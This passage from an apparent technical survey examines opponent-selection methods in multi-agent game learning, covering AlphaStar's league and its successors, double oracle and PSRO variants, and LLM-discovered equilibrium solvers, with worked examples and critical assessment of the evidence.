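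Two features of the test may have favoured the larger leagues. The Elo ratings come from games against 57 test agents, 20 of which were early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters was probably better prepared for them. If every learner had its own 10 billion steps, the larger leagues also used more computation in total. The tests don't show how much the main agent would have improved if it had used the exploiters' share of the hardware itself.

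### Latest self or past selves

Vinyals and colleagues also compared four rules for choosing opponents, using only main agents. They measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half latest self, half PFSP | 1,540 | About 70% |
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
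| PFSP only | 1,273 | About 70% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |

Nearly all of the agents' strength came from playing against their current selves. Agents that never did so were 246 to 376 points weaker than those that did nothing else. Training against past versions limited forgetting. The agent that trained only against its current self lost, on average, slightly more than half of its games against the past version that beat it most often, while agents that trained against past versions won about 70% of the equivalent games.

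The mixture kept both advantages with almost no downside, but it rated only 21 Elo points above latest-self play, so a developer who looked only at Elo could reasonably have dropped the past opponents. The runs were shorter than the full training run, which gave forgetting less time to do harm. The short runs may also partly explain the very low rating for uniform sampling.

### Did the full league stop cycling?

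After the full run, Vinyals and colleagues held a tournament among all the players. For each point in training, they computed the league's equilibrium, the mixture of players that is hardest for any other player in the league to exploit. The equilibrium gave most weight to recent players. One player entered it when created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated that player. If the league had been cycling, old players would have kept their place or come back.

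They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because far more groups of three include an exploiter. The 900 players form about 121 million groups. Saving a copy every 2 billion steps for 190 billion steps gives each of the three main agents about 95 copies, or roughly 285 in total, which form about 3.8 million groups. By these estimates, cycles were still about 500 times as common in groups with an exploiter (2.6%) as in groups of main agents alone (0.005%).

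StarCraft II therefore has many cycles, and exploiters found them, while successive main agents mostly improved on one another. This fits the league's purpose, but it is also expected when agents play at least half of their games against the league's past players, so it is weak evidence about strategies that no league member used.

DeepMind trained 17 validation agents as a test and kept them out of the league. Each followed one hand-picked strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. As training went on, the main agents did better against these validation agents, and the main exploiters did worse against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

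The exploiters may have declined because they no longer had enough training time to find the main agent's weaknesses, rather than because few weaknesses remained. A main exploiter restarts from the imitation network each time, and has the same 4 billion steps to beat an opponent that keeps improving. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own version of AlphaStar's league, and favour this explanation.

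### The ladder and the Cannon Rush

AlphaStar played people on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, compared with an average of 3,699 for the imitation network. All three ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

These are strong results against a broad range of opponents, but they come from only 30 games per race for the final agents, after 60 for an earlier version. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing it and could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues write that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". When players recognized AlphaStar during the earlier round, the team stopped the test.

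DeepMind released the recordings, and Huang and colleagues found games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. Their main example is the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons, normally defensive structures, next to the opponent's base in the first minutes of the game. A player who sees the rush early can stop it. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing, and in the games they describe, it reacted too late.

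These losses are more informative because DeepMind's own validation set included a cannon rush. The main agents' results against the validation agents had improved throughout training, yet people could still beat AlphaStar with the same basic strategy. A validation agent plays the strategy only as well as its training allows, while a good human player may place the cannons better or adapt when the first attempt fails. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the cannon rush worked, and no player on the ladder had the chance to repeat it knowingly against AlphaStar. The losses are evidence that the exploiters left a weakness open, but they aren't enough to estimate how large it was.

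Professional players who knew the system had a similar impression. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost all five games of an exhibition series to a preliminary version in December 2018, but later won a game against a prototype that had to view the map through a camera. In DeepMind's announcement, MaNa praised the final version but added that a professional could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### A small league with too few ideas

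DeepMind ran 192,000 games of StarCraft II at once, which few organisations can do. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller copy of the league, built by a team at Tencent. The system played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, and generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. Its first version had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several attempts it settled within days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches. The exploiters did not push it towards other strategies, because they used few unit types themselves.

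Han and colleagues trace part of the problem to restarting exploiters from the imitation network. At their training speed, giving an exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than 10 days per attempt. With fewer steps, a restarted exploiter could hardly catch up with the main agent, and it fell further behind with each restart. Their imitation network was also weaker than DeepMind's, so exploiters needed more training to catch up.

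They changed some of the exploiters to start from one of six imitation networks, each trained further on human games with a particular unit or tactic, such as the flying Mutalisk or an attack with workers. This added variety that the league had not developed through its own learning.

Each exploiter also continued from a past exploiter when it could, instead of always restarting from its imitation network. A past exploiter qualified if it won between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent and no exploiter had continued from it before. The new exploiter picked the one with the win rate closest to 50%, or restarted from its imitation network if none qualified. A win rate in that range suggests that a strategy has promise but needs work, so the rule lets exploiters improve strategies that AlphaStar's main exploiters would have thrown away.

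Han and colleagues tested the changes by running different leagues for a week each on the same hardware. With the new exploiters, the league as a whole scored only slightly higher in RPP than the copy of AlphaStar's league, but its main agents clearly improved. This is good evidence for variety among exploiters, because the main agent had no more computing power than before and each exploiter had half as much.

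A penalty that kept each agent close to a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier also brought a clear gain, both for the main agents and for the whole league. The penalty changes how an agent learns, not which opponents it plays. In the full 57-day run, Han and colleagues switched it on after 42 days, and all types of agent then improved faster.

The resulting agent won all 24 games against two Master players (one rank below Grandmaster) and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. No player had more than 13 games against it, which is too few to tell whether someone could have learned to beat it reliably.

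### Exploiters with assignments

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, kept AlphaStar's roles but told most exploiters what to try. Their agent, ROA-Star, played Protoss against Protoss on one map. The league kept a list of 193 strategies from human games and recorded two figures for each: how often the main agent won with it, and how far the main agent strayed from it when told to follow it. At each restart, an exploiter became one of three types:

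- With a 50% chance, it started from the imitation network and received a strategy that the main agent executed poorly. It earned a reward for each correct building or unit up to its first mistake. Such an exploiter can bring an unfamiliar plan into the league.
- With a 30% chance, it started from the current main agent and received one of the main agent's most successful strategies. It practised this strategy alone and could find weaknesses in how the main agent fights.
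- With a 20% chance, it searched freely, as in AlphaStar.

The reward in the first case addresses a problem with AlphaStar's, which was based on overall similarity to a human strategy. An exploiter could collect most of AlphaStar's reward by building the common units and skipping the crucial one. For six rarely used strategies, Huang and colleagues measured how often an exploiter made the last item in the sequence correctly, given that everything before it was right. The rate was 0% for all six strategies with AlphaStar's reward and between 50% and 80% with their own.

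Agents also earned a reward for scouting. A second network, trained on human games, predicted the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and agents received the reward when new information improved the prediction.

Huang and colleagues trained five versions for five days each, then played their main agents against one another and measured each agent's win rate against its toughest opponent. Their copy of AlphaStar won 6% of these games. The rate was 12% with exploiters that received random strategies, about 20% with either the new exploiters or the scouting network alone, and 50% with both. A good range of opponents seems to help most when the agent can recognise which one it is facing.

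After 10 days, the gap between the copy of AlphaStar and ROA-Star was wide, and it was much wider in the worst case than on average:

| Tested against all players in both leagues | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of the main agent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate of the main agent | 1% | 44% |
| RPP of the league | 22% | 78% |

The 1% figure doesn't apply to DeepMind's original AlphaStar. The main agent in the copy of AlphaStar, training at about 11,000 steps per second, had completed around 10 billion steps, roughly 5% of the original's total.

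In the most useful test, three professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch the recordings between games and were encouraged to look for weaknesses, and two of them chose to be paid more for a win than for a loss. ROA-Star started well, but its win rate fell as the players became familiar with it. It finished 12–8 against one player and 10–10 against each of the other two.

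AlphaStar's ladder games could not measure this kind of repeated play. Nobody found a trick that worked every time, which is evidence of robustness. The falling win rate shows that an agent's first few games against a strong player can overstate its strength. The test stopped after 20 games.

### Faster exploiters

Training exploiters takes up most of a league's computation, and they take longer to succeed as the main agent improves. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) tried to speed up this training at the game company Ubisoft, where developers may change a game daily and can't wait weeks for an agent.

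An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether it has won. But the main agent already contains a running estimate of its own prospects, and because the game is zero-sum, bad prospects for the main agent are good ones for the exploiter. The Minimax Exploiter uses this estimate as extra feedback after every move:

R′ = R − αγ max Q(s′, a).

R is the usual reward, s′ is the situation after the move, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do if it plays a. The maximum runs over the main agent's possible actions. γ is a discount factor just below 1, α sets the strength of the extra feedback, and the second term is zero when the game ends.

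Suppose a win gives a reward of 10, α is 0.01 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A move that leaves the main agent expecting a score of 6 gives the exploiter an extra reward of −0.06, while a move that leaves it expecting −2 gives 0.02. An exploiter could then collect small rewards forever by staying ahead without finishing the game. To prevent this, Bairamian and colleagues lower the extra reward so that it is never positive. The two moves then give −0.16 and −0.08, so the second is still better by 0.08.

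The Minimax Exploiter was tested in For Honor, a sword-fighting game, with a league of one main agent and one main exploiter. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the league produced 11 successful Minimax Exploiters in each of three runs, while leagues with other kinds of exploiter produced at most 9. The main agents from the best run of each league then played 1,000 duels against one another.

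| Main agent trained with | Against Ordinary | Against Defensive | Against Aggressive | Against Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exploiters | – | 67% | 24% | 20% |
| Defensive exploiters (penalty for being hit) | 33% | – | 21% | 30% |
| Aggressive exploiters (reward for hitting) | 76% | 79% | – | 34% |
| Minimax Exploiters | 80% | 70% | 66% | – |

The main agent that trained with Minimax Exploiters beat all the others. The number of successful exploiters can't fully explain this, because defensive exploiters succeeded more often than ordinary ones, yet the main agent that trained with them lost two thirds of its duels against the one that trained with ordinary exploiters. A main agent's strength also depends on what it learns from its exploiters, as well as how quickly they succeed.

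The method may also miss some weaknesses, because it guides the exploiter towards situations that the main agent knows are bad. A hidden weakness is likely to be in a situation where the main agent wrongly believes it is winning, and there the extra feedback steers the exploiter away. Bairamian and colleagues kept α small because the estimate is imperfect, and an experiment with Connect Four, in which the opponent's evaluation looked only three moves ahead, supports their caution. An agent that relied on the evaluation alone failed to learn, while one that mixed a little of it with the real result learned faster than an ordinary agent. The researchers did not train new attackers against the finished For Honor agents, so the duels show which agent was strongest but not how exploitable any of them was.

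### Leagues since 2024

Later studies compare leagues with other schedules or change one part of a league, but none described here removes the roles one at a time, as DeepMind did.

In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained two agents in MicroRTS, a much simpler strategy game. They used PFSP to choose opponents from a set of scripted programs and a league of past versions. One agent only had to learn to win. The other also had to follow commands such as "build heavy units" or "expand the economy", which a separate program selected during play.

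The ordinary agent won at least 96% of its games against nine of 12 test opponents. Against the two strongest opponents it had never met in training, it won 1% and 55%. The agent trained with commands won 34% and 97% against the same two. It did about as well when it kept one suitable set of commands for the whole game, so the benefit came from training with commands rather than switching between them. Like AlphaStar's main agents, which had to follow human strategies, it had to practise plans that it might otherwise have abandoned. Leenders and colleagues trained each agent only once and tested both on one map used in training, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

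*Learning to Contest* (2026) compares training against a single fixed cheater with training against a growing pool of trained exploiters. In its task, six agents share a resource, and one of them may try to take more than its share. Agents trained against the fixed cheater had an exploitability between 1.90 and 2.24, on a scale where a group with no protection scores 6, while those trained against the pool scored between 1.20 and 1.51. The comparison covers 25 training runs, 15 of them with exploiters, which makes it more reliable than most. But because the fixed cheater never changed its behavior, the result shows the value of opponents that learn, not the advantage of a league over simpler forms of self-play.

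*FightLadder* (2024) makes that second comparison in the fighting game Street Fighter. League training and computed mixtures both gave higher Elo ratings than fictitious self-play or two agents that learned independently. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis that includes the same project, also tests each frozen agent against a new exploiter trained to beat it. It reports that the league and the computed mixtures produced more robust agents, but the exploiters learned to beat every agent, and the one trained against the league's agent won about 94% of the time.

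## What changes when game theory sets the mixture of opponents?

AlphaStar's developers set the proportions of opponents in their league by hand. For example, a main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents. Game theory offers a way to calculate the proportions instead. A solver treats the table of results between the pool's members as a small game in which each player only chooses which agent to use. The next learner then trains against opponents drawn from that game's Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents.

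### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) used this idea to plan a robot's path across a room where an opponent has placed cameras. The robot picks a path, the opponent picks the camera positions, and neither sees the other's choice. There are far too many paths to list in a table, but if the planner knows how likely each camera position is, an ordinary route-finding algorithm can quickly find the path with the lowest expected cost. That path is a best response, and a procedure that returns one is called an oracle. The method is called double oracle because it uses one for each player.

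The algorithm starts with one arbitrary policy per player and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in the table of scores between the policies found so far.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of known policies.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other player's mixture among all the policies in the game, including those outside the table.
4. Add the best responses to the table, or stop if neither of them is new.

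In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm takes three rounds when it starts from rock alone. Each row of the table shows a policy's scores against rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Table of scores | Equilibrium mixture | Best response to it | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock: 0 | 100% rock | Paper, which scores +1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock: 0, −1<br>Paper: +1, 0 | 100% paper | Scissors, which scores +1 | 1 |
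| 3 | Rock: 0, −1, +1<br>Paper: +1, 0, −1<br>Scissors: −1, +1, 0 | A third of each | Nothing scores above 0 | 0 |

In round 2, rock is still in the table but gets no weight, because paper does better than rock against both rock and paper. When double oracle then adds scissors, rock and paper are still in the table, so the solver has to give all three equal weight. A learner that only countered its latest opponent would go back to rock instead. Fictitious play approaches the even mixture only gradually.

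When the algorithm stops, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game, because each player's best response is already in the table and no policy in the table improves on the solver's mixtures. The algorithm must stop eventually, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies and every round before the last adds at least one to the table.

The best responses also measure how far the mixtures are from equilibrium. The first player's best score against the second player's mixture is an upper bound on the value of the game, and the lowest score the second player can force on the first player's mixture is a lower bound. Half the gap between the bounds is the exploitability. In round 1 of the example, the bounds are +1 and −1, so the exploitability is 1.

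On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible camera placements, double oracle solved the game in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104.2 seconds. By the end, double oracle's table held at most 48 placements, so most were never needed. McMahan and colleagues expected this kind of saving because some strategies, such as a path that takes the robot far out of its way, may never be a best response to anything.

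### Policy-space response oracles

In a game as large as StarCraft, nobody can compute an exact best response or even the exact score of one agent against another. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaces both with approximations. In its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a new policy learns by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the solver's mixture. It then stops learning and joins the pool, and simulated games are used to estimate its scores against the others. If both players have the same role, a pool of 100 policies requires results for 4,950 pairs, and the next policy adds 100 more.

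Lanctot and colleagues wanted to stop agents from overfitting to the opponents they train with. They trained pairs of agents in a game of laser tag, then matched each agent with partners from other training runs that differed only in the random seed. On a small map, the players' combined reward fell from 30.44 with the original partner to 20.03 with the new ones, a drop of 34%. On a larger map, the drop was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO, with ten levels of policies, reduced the drops to 5.5% and 15%. This version of laser tag is not zero-sum, because a tag earns a point without taking one from the other player, so these figures show less overfitting but do not measure exploitability.

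The solver decides how often the learner plays each opponent, so choosing a solver amounts to choosing an opponent schedule. Several older methods differ only in the weights. Suppose that the pool holds four frozen policies while a fifth is in training:

| Weight on frozen policies 1 to 4 | Weight on the current learner | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Iterated best response: always the newest frozen policy |
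| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Latest-self play |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the table | 0 | Double oracle |

AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) only partly fits this scheme, because its weights change with the learner's own win rates. An equilibrium depends only on results between frozen policies, so the learner faces the same mixture for a whole round. If a member with no weight can beat the learner, the learner gets no practice against it during that round. The next table will include that loss, though, and the solver can then give the member some weight.

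Lanctot and colleagues worried that a policy trained only against an equilibrium would cope badly with situations that equilibrium play never reaches, so their solvers guarantee every policy a minimum share of the games. With ten policies and a setting of 0.4, each gets at least 4%. In Leduc poker, 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability of the settings they tried, while 0.1 was best for beating weaker opponents.

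Early in training on Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), but it then levelled off, and NFSP ended with lower exploitability. The proposed explanation is that NFSP learns more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO mixes only by picking a whole policy before the game. PSRO scored higher against fixed opponents, so it may be the better choice for exploiting weak play. However, it did not outperform simpler methods in the 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues.

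### Why approximate best responses break the guarantee

Double oracle's guarantee depends on exact best responses. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) includes a game that helps show why. The game is rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 0.4.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
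| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Fourth | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper and then scissors, as before. Rock, paper and scissors each score 0 against an even mixture of the three, while the fourth strategy scores 0.4. Computing an exact best response therefore finds the fourth strategy, which is the equilibrium.

Now suppose the fourth strategy takes a long sequence of correct moves, and reinforcement learning never discovers it. Everything the learner tries scores at most 0 against the mixture, just as it would if training had converged. Training therefore stops, even though the mixture loses 0.4 per game to the fourth strategy.

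An approximate best response would be good enough if its error had a known limit. In a symmetric game, if the learner scores g against the mixture and no policy could score more than g + δ, the mixture's exploitability is at most g + δ. But reinforcement learning doesn't provide a value for δ. Nor can the algorithm be relied on to run out of new policies, because a neural network can represent a practically endless number of slightly different ones.

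Errors in the table can also make the solver choose the wrong mixture. Suppose the pool has two policies, and B beats A in 52% of games. The equilibrium puts all its weight on B. If the developer estimates the result from 100 games, B will win fewer than 50 of them about 31% of the time. The solver will then put all the weight on A, and the next learner will train against A instead of B.

As with fictitious play, the guarantee covers the mixture and not any single policy in it, so a developer who wants the protection of an equilibrium has to keep every policy that has weight in it. In the laser-tag experiments on the small map, the full mixture lost 5.5% of its reward with unfamiliar partners, while its highest-level policy alone lost 14.7%. On the larger map, the single policy lost slightly less than the mixture (11.8% against 15%), so keeping only one policy is not always harmful.

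### How many rounds it can take

Even with exact best responses, the double oracle algorithm is slow in some games. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description.

In one of these games, both players secretly pick a whole number from 0 up to some maximum. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. If the numbers are equal, both players score 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the maximum.

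If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points while any larger number wins only 1. The equilibrium of the new table is 1, and the best response to that is 2. The algorithm moves up one number per round, and the mixture's exploitability stays at 2 until the last round. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, one digit per move, there are 1,048,576 possible numbers, so the algorithm needs more than a million rounds. Each extra digit doubles that total but adds only a few states to the game. Starting from random numbers reduces the number of rounds, but the expected number is still exponential in the number of digits.

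The result is weaker for games with a tree of positions, such as poker, because the proof there assumes the worst starting policies and the worst choice whenever several equilibria or best responses are equally good. For zero-sum trees, the proof also fails if the algorithm adds a best response only when it improves a player's score by some minimum amount. Requiring that minimum doesn't help in the number game, where every step brings a large improvement. Zhang and Sandholm also point to two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, whose number of rounds on such trees is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

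In practice, double oracle tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. The lower bounds mean that it isn't guaranteed to be fast in every game, but they don't show that PSRO is slow in StarCraft or Stratego. Fictitious play has no clear advantage in theory. Double oracle needs at most as many rounds as there are deterministic policies. As of 2024, it was unknown whether fictitious play always converges in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of deterministic policies.

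### Rounds that make the mixture worse

Adding a best response can temporarily raise exploitability. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors beats paper by 2 points instead of 1, suppose double oracle starts with rock, which has an exploitability of 1. It then adds paper, and the equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper. But paper loses to scissors by 2 points, so exploitability has doubled, and a developer who had to stop training here would be better off with rock.

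| Pool | Equilibrium of the table | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture of the pool | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1 |
| Rock and paper | Paper | 2 | Half rock, half paper | 0.5 |
| All three | 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | The same | 0 |

The solver chooses paper because it considers only opponents in the table, which doesn't include scissors yet. "Anytime" variants of PSRO instead look for the mixture that does best against the strongest opponent to it in the whole game. The old mixture is still available after the pool grows, so exploitability never rises if the search is exact. These variants need extra training because the solver needs new best responses from outside the pool while it adjusts the mixture.

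Zhang and Sandholm describe self-play PSRO as adding randomised policies to the pool in the hope of speeding up learning. This could help in rock-paper-scissors, for example, where double oracle has to collect three deterministic policies before it can mix them evenly, but a single randomised policy that plays each move a third of the time is already an equilibrium.

### Rectified Nash training

PSRO can also stop growing its pool too early for some purposes. Once the pool can produce an equilibrium mixture, no new policy gains anything against that mixture. In the disc game, any three agents that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle around the centre are enough to produce such a mixture. Agents farther from the centre win by larger margins, so a wider pool would exploit weak opponents better.

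Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash training to keep such a pool growing. Each agent with weight in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the agents its predecessor beats or ties, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. Rock's successor, for example, trains against rock and scissors but not against paper. Training each style on its strengths pushes the three styles apart. If each trained against the style that beats it, they would become more alike, because training rock against paper would make it more like scissors.

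The objective behind this rule is effective diversity:

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0),

where pᵢ is agent i's weight in the equilibrium, φ(i, j) is its average score against agent j, and the sum runs over all pairs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each of the three winning pairs contributes 1/9, so d = 1/3. If every win were worth only 0.2, d would be about 0.07. Both pools can mix to avoid losing on average, but the first can beat a player who always chooses rock by 1 point per game and the second by only 0.2. If one agent beats all the others, d is zero.

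Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash training on Blotto and Lotto, two games with strong cycles. In Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas. Lotto is a related game with continuous choices. They gave each method the same amount of best-response training and compared the resulting pools by relative population performance, the measure DeepMind later used for AlphaStar's leagues. Rectified Nash training beat the equilibrium mixture, uniform sampling and latest-self play in both games. The equilibrium mixture did about as well as uniform sampling, so solving for the equilibrium brought no clear benefit by itself.

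Latest-self play came last, but only its final agent was compared with the other methods' whole pools. When all the agents from its run were included, it still came last in Lotto, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed the equilibrium mixture and uniform sampling. Part of its disadvantage in Blotto therefore came from leaving out its earlier agents.

Rectified Nash training can get stuck in the four-strategy game. After it has found rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against an even mix of rock and scissors. Rock scores 0.5 against that mix and the fourth strategy scores 0.4, so the best response is rock again. The same happens to paper and scissors, so nothing new enters the pool, even though the fourth strategy beats every mixture of the strategies already there. McAleer and colleagues used this game to prove that the method does not always converge to an equilibrium, and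 it rarely converged in their tests on randomly generated games.

This objection is serious if the aim is an unexploitable agent, but less so if the aim is a pool with many effective styles. Even then, Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method could fill the pool with narrow specialists if every agent has some weakness that no other agent shares.

### Training several policies at once

Each round of PSRO is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and the next round can't begin until it ends. The parallel version that Lanctot and colleagues tested trains every level at once, but users must fix the number of levels in advance, and changes in the lower levels keep disturbing the higher ones. When McAleer and colleagues tested this version in random games with a constant learning rate, it almost never converged.

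Pipeline PSRO trains several policies at once and freezes them in order. Suppose ten policies are frozen and three are in training. Policy 11 trains against the equilibrium of the first ten. Policy 12 trains against the equilibrium of the first eleven, although policy 11 is still changing, and policy 13 trains against the equilibrium of the first twelve. When policy 11 stops improving, the algorithm freezes it and starts policy 14. Policy 12 now has a fixed set of opponents and a head start from its earlier training.

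Only the lowest policy in training can join the frozen pool, and it always finishes training against a fixed mixture. With exact best responses, the method therefore has the same guarantee as double oracle. In Leduc poker, with three policies training at a time, it reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler scheme that trained every learner against the same mixture.

McAleer and colleagues also trained Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. After 820,000 games of training, it won an average of 71% of its games against four existing programs. This was a modest test, because such programs could not beat even intermediate human players. New best responses gained less and less against the mixture as training went on. Like the declining success of AlphaStar's exploiters, this could mean either that fewer weaknesses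 remained or that the learners were failing to find them.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the resources each round needs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) proposes removing the simulated games from the method, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to make the method work with less game data.

### Rewarding new policies for being different

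Another way to improve the pool is to change the learner's objective. The learner still tries to score well against the mixture, but it also earns a bonus for differing from existing policies:

objective = score against the mixture + λ × diversity,

where λ sets the size of the bonus. *A-PSRO* (2023) gives a reason for doing this. In a strongly cyclic game, a best response may follow the cycle without moving towards the equilibrium. The four-strategy game is a small example. Against rock, paper scores 1 and the fourth strategy only 0.4, so plain best responses go round the cycle first. The learner would choose the fourth strategy immediately if its diversity bonus exceeded paper's by more than 0.6.

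The effect depends on how diversity is defined. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes diversity of behaviour from diversity of response. Two policies that choose different moves but get the same results against every opponent differ only in behaviour. Response diversity concerns differences in results, and it builds on the gamescape, the set of all result profiles that mixtures of the pool's members can produce. A new policy expands the gamescape if it has a pattern of wins and losses that no mixture of the current members can produce, so adding a second copy of scissors to a pool of rock, paper and scissors leaves the gamescape unchanged.

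However, expanding the gamescape is not always useful. A policy that always resigns scores −1 against rock, paper and scissors. No mixture of the three has that profile, so a measure based only on new profiles would reward it. Effective diversity avoids this problem because this policy has no weight in the equilibrium. A large diversity bonus also means that the new policy is no longer a best response, even if training works perfectly. To keep double oracle's guarantee, developers would have to remove the bonus before treating a failure to find improvements as evidence of convergence.

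### Solvers written by language models

Some researchers now use language models to write parts of PSRO. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses them to generate policies as readable code. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to write the solver. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes.

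The search began with uniform weights. It could separately rewrite the solver that chose training opponents and the solver that chose the final mixture. AlphaEvolve scored each version by its exploitability in four small games after 100 rounds of PSRO. Li and colleagues then tested the best version on 14 other games, including variants of poker, Liar's Dice, Blotto and Battleship.

The resulting solver, SHOR-PSRO, combined several techniques and changed their balance over time. To learn which parts mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one by one and averaged the change in exploitability over the middle half of the test games. Removing the central routine, which shifts weight towards policies that would have scored better so far, raised exploitability about 18-fold. Removing either the changing schedule or the blending of techniques lowered it by about 4%, so the language model had added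 complications that did not help on new games.

They then wrote a simpler solver, Projection Matching PSRO (PM-PSRO). At each step, it takes each policy's expected score against the opponents' current mixture, subtracts the average of those scores, and adds the result to that policy's running total. It then gives each policy with a positive total a weight proportional to that total.

For example, suppose three policies first score 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. Their average is 0.1, so their totals become 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the first policy gets all the weight. The opponents adapt, and the scores change to −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting the new average of 0.1 and adding the results gives totals of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, so the weights are now 25%, 75% and 0. Ordinary regret matching, which subtracts the score of the player's current mixture instead of the simple average, would give 40%, 60% and 0. PM-PSRO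 takes more of these steps as the pool grows. It averages the weights over all the steps and uses the result for training and for the final mixture.

PM-PSRO's exploitability on the test games was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's. Li and colleagues compared both with five existing solvers, including uniform weights and, in two-player games, the exact equilibrium. The two new solvers ranked in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12. They also beat every existing solver on sets of 1,000 randomly generated games.

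These results are good evidence that the usual uniform or equilibrium weights can be improved on, even when the best responses are exact. It is less clear how much of the gain would hold in a large game. Li and colleagues computed every best response and every score exactly, in games with fewer than 350,000 distinct situations for the players, whereas Rudolph and colleagues used games with millions. With approximate best responses and noisy scores, a 13% difference between solvers could easily disappear. The search also ran only once, the new solvers have not been proven to converge, and the comparison left out earlier methods in which a neural network learns to act as the solver.

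## How does the choice of opponents show up in the way an agent plays?

Two agents with the same win rate can play very differently. One may take risks that the other avoids, or depend on habits that only its training partners share. An agent's opponents help shape its style, but so do its reward, its network and the rules of the game. Few experiments change the opponents while keeping everything else the same, so it is often hard to tell which of these is responsible for an agent's style.

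### Racing against unfamiliar drivers

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small drones to race through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second. They compared four kinds of training, all with the same learning algorithm:

- Solo training: the drone learns to fly fast and cannot observe other drones.
- Joint training: four agents learn at the same time and always race one another.
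- Past selves: one agent races against its own earlier checkpoints.
- League: the agent meets its own checkpoints 75% of the time and otherwise races against drivers from a fixed group of 20.

The 20 fixed drivers were four solo-trained agents, which fly the fastest line regardless of who is in the way, and 16 copies of jointly trained agents from various stages of training. When the learner faced its own checkpoints, recent ones were drawn more often. Checkpoint k was weighted by k^0.9, so with 55 checkpoints the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest, but still made up only 3.4% of those draws.

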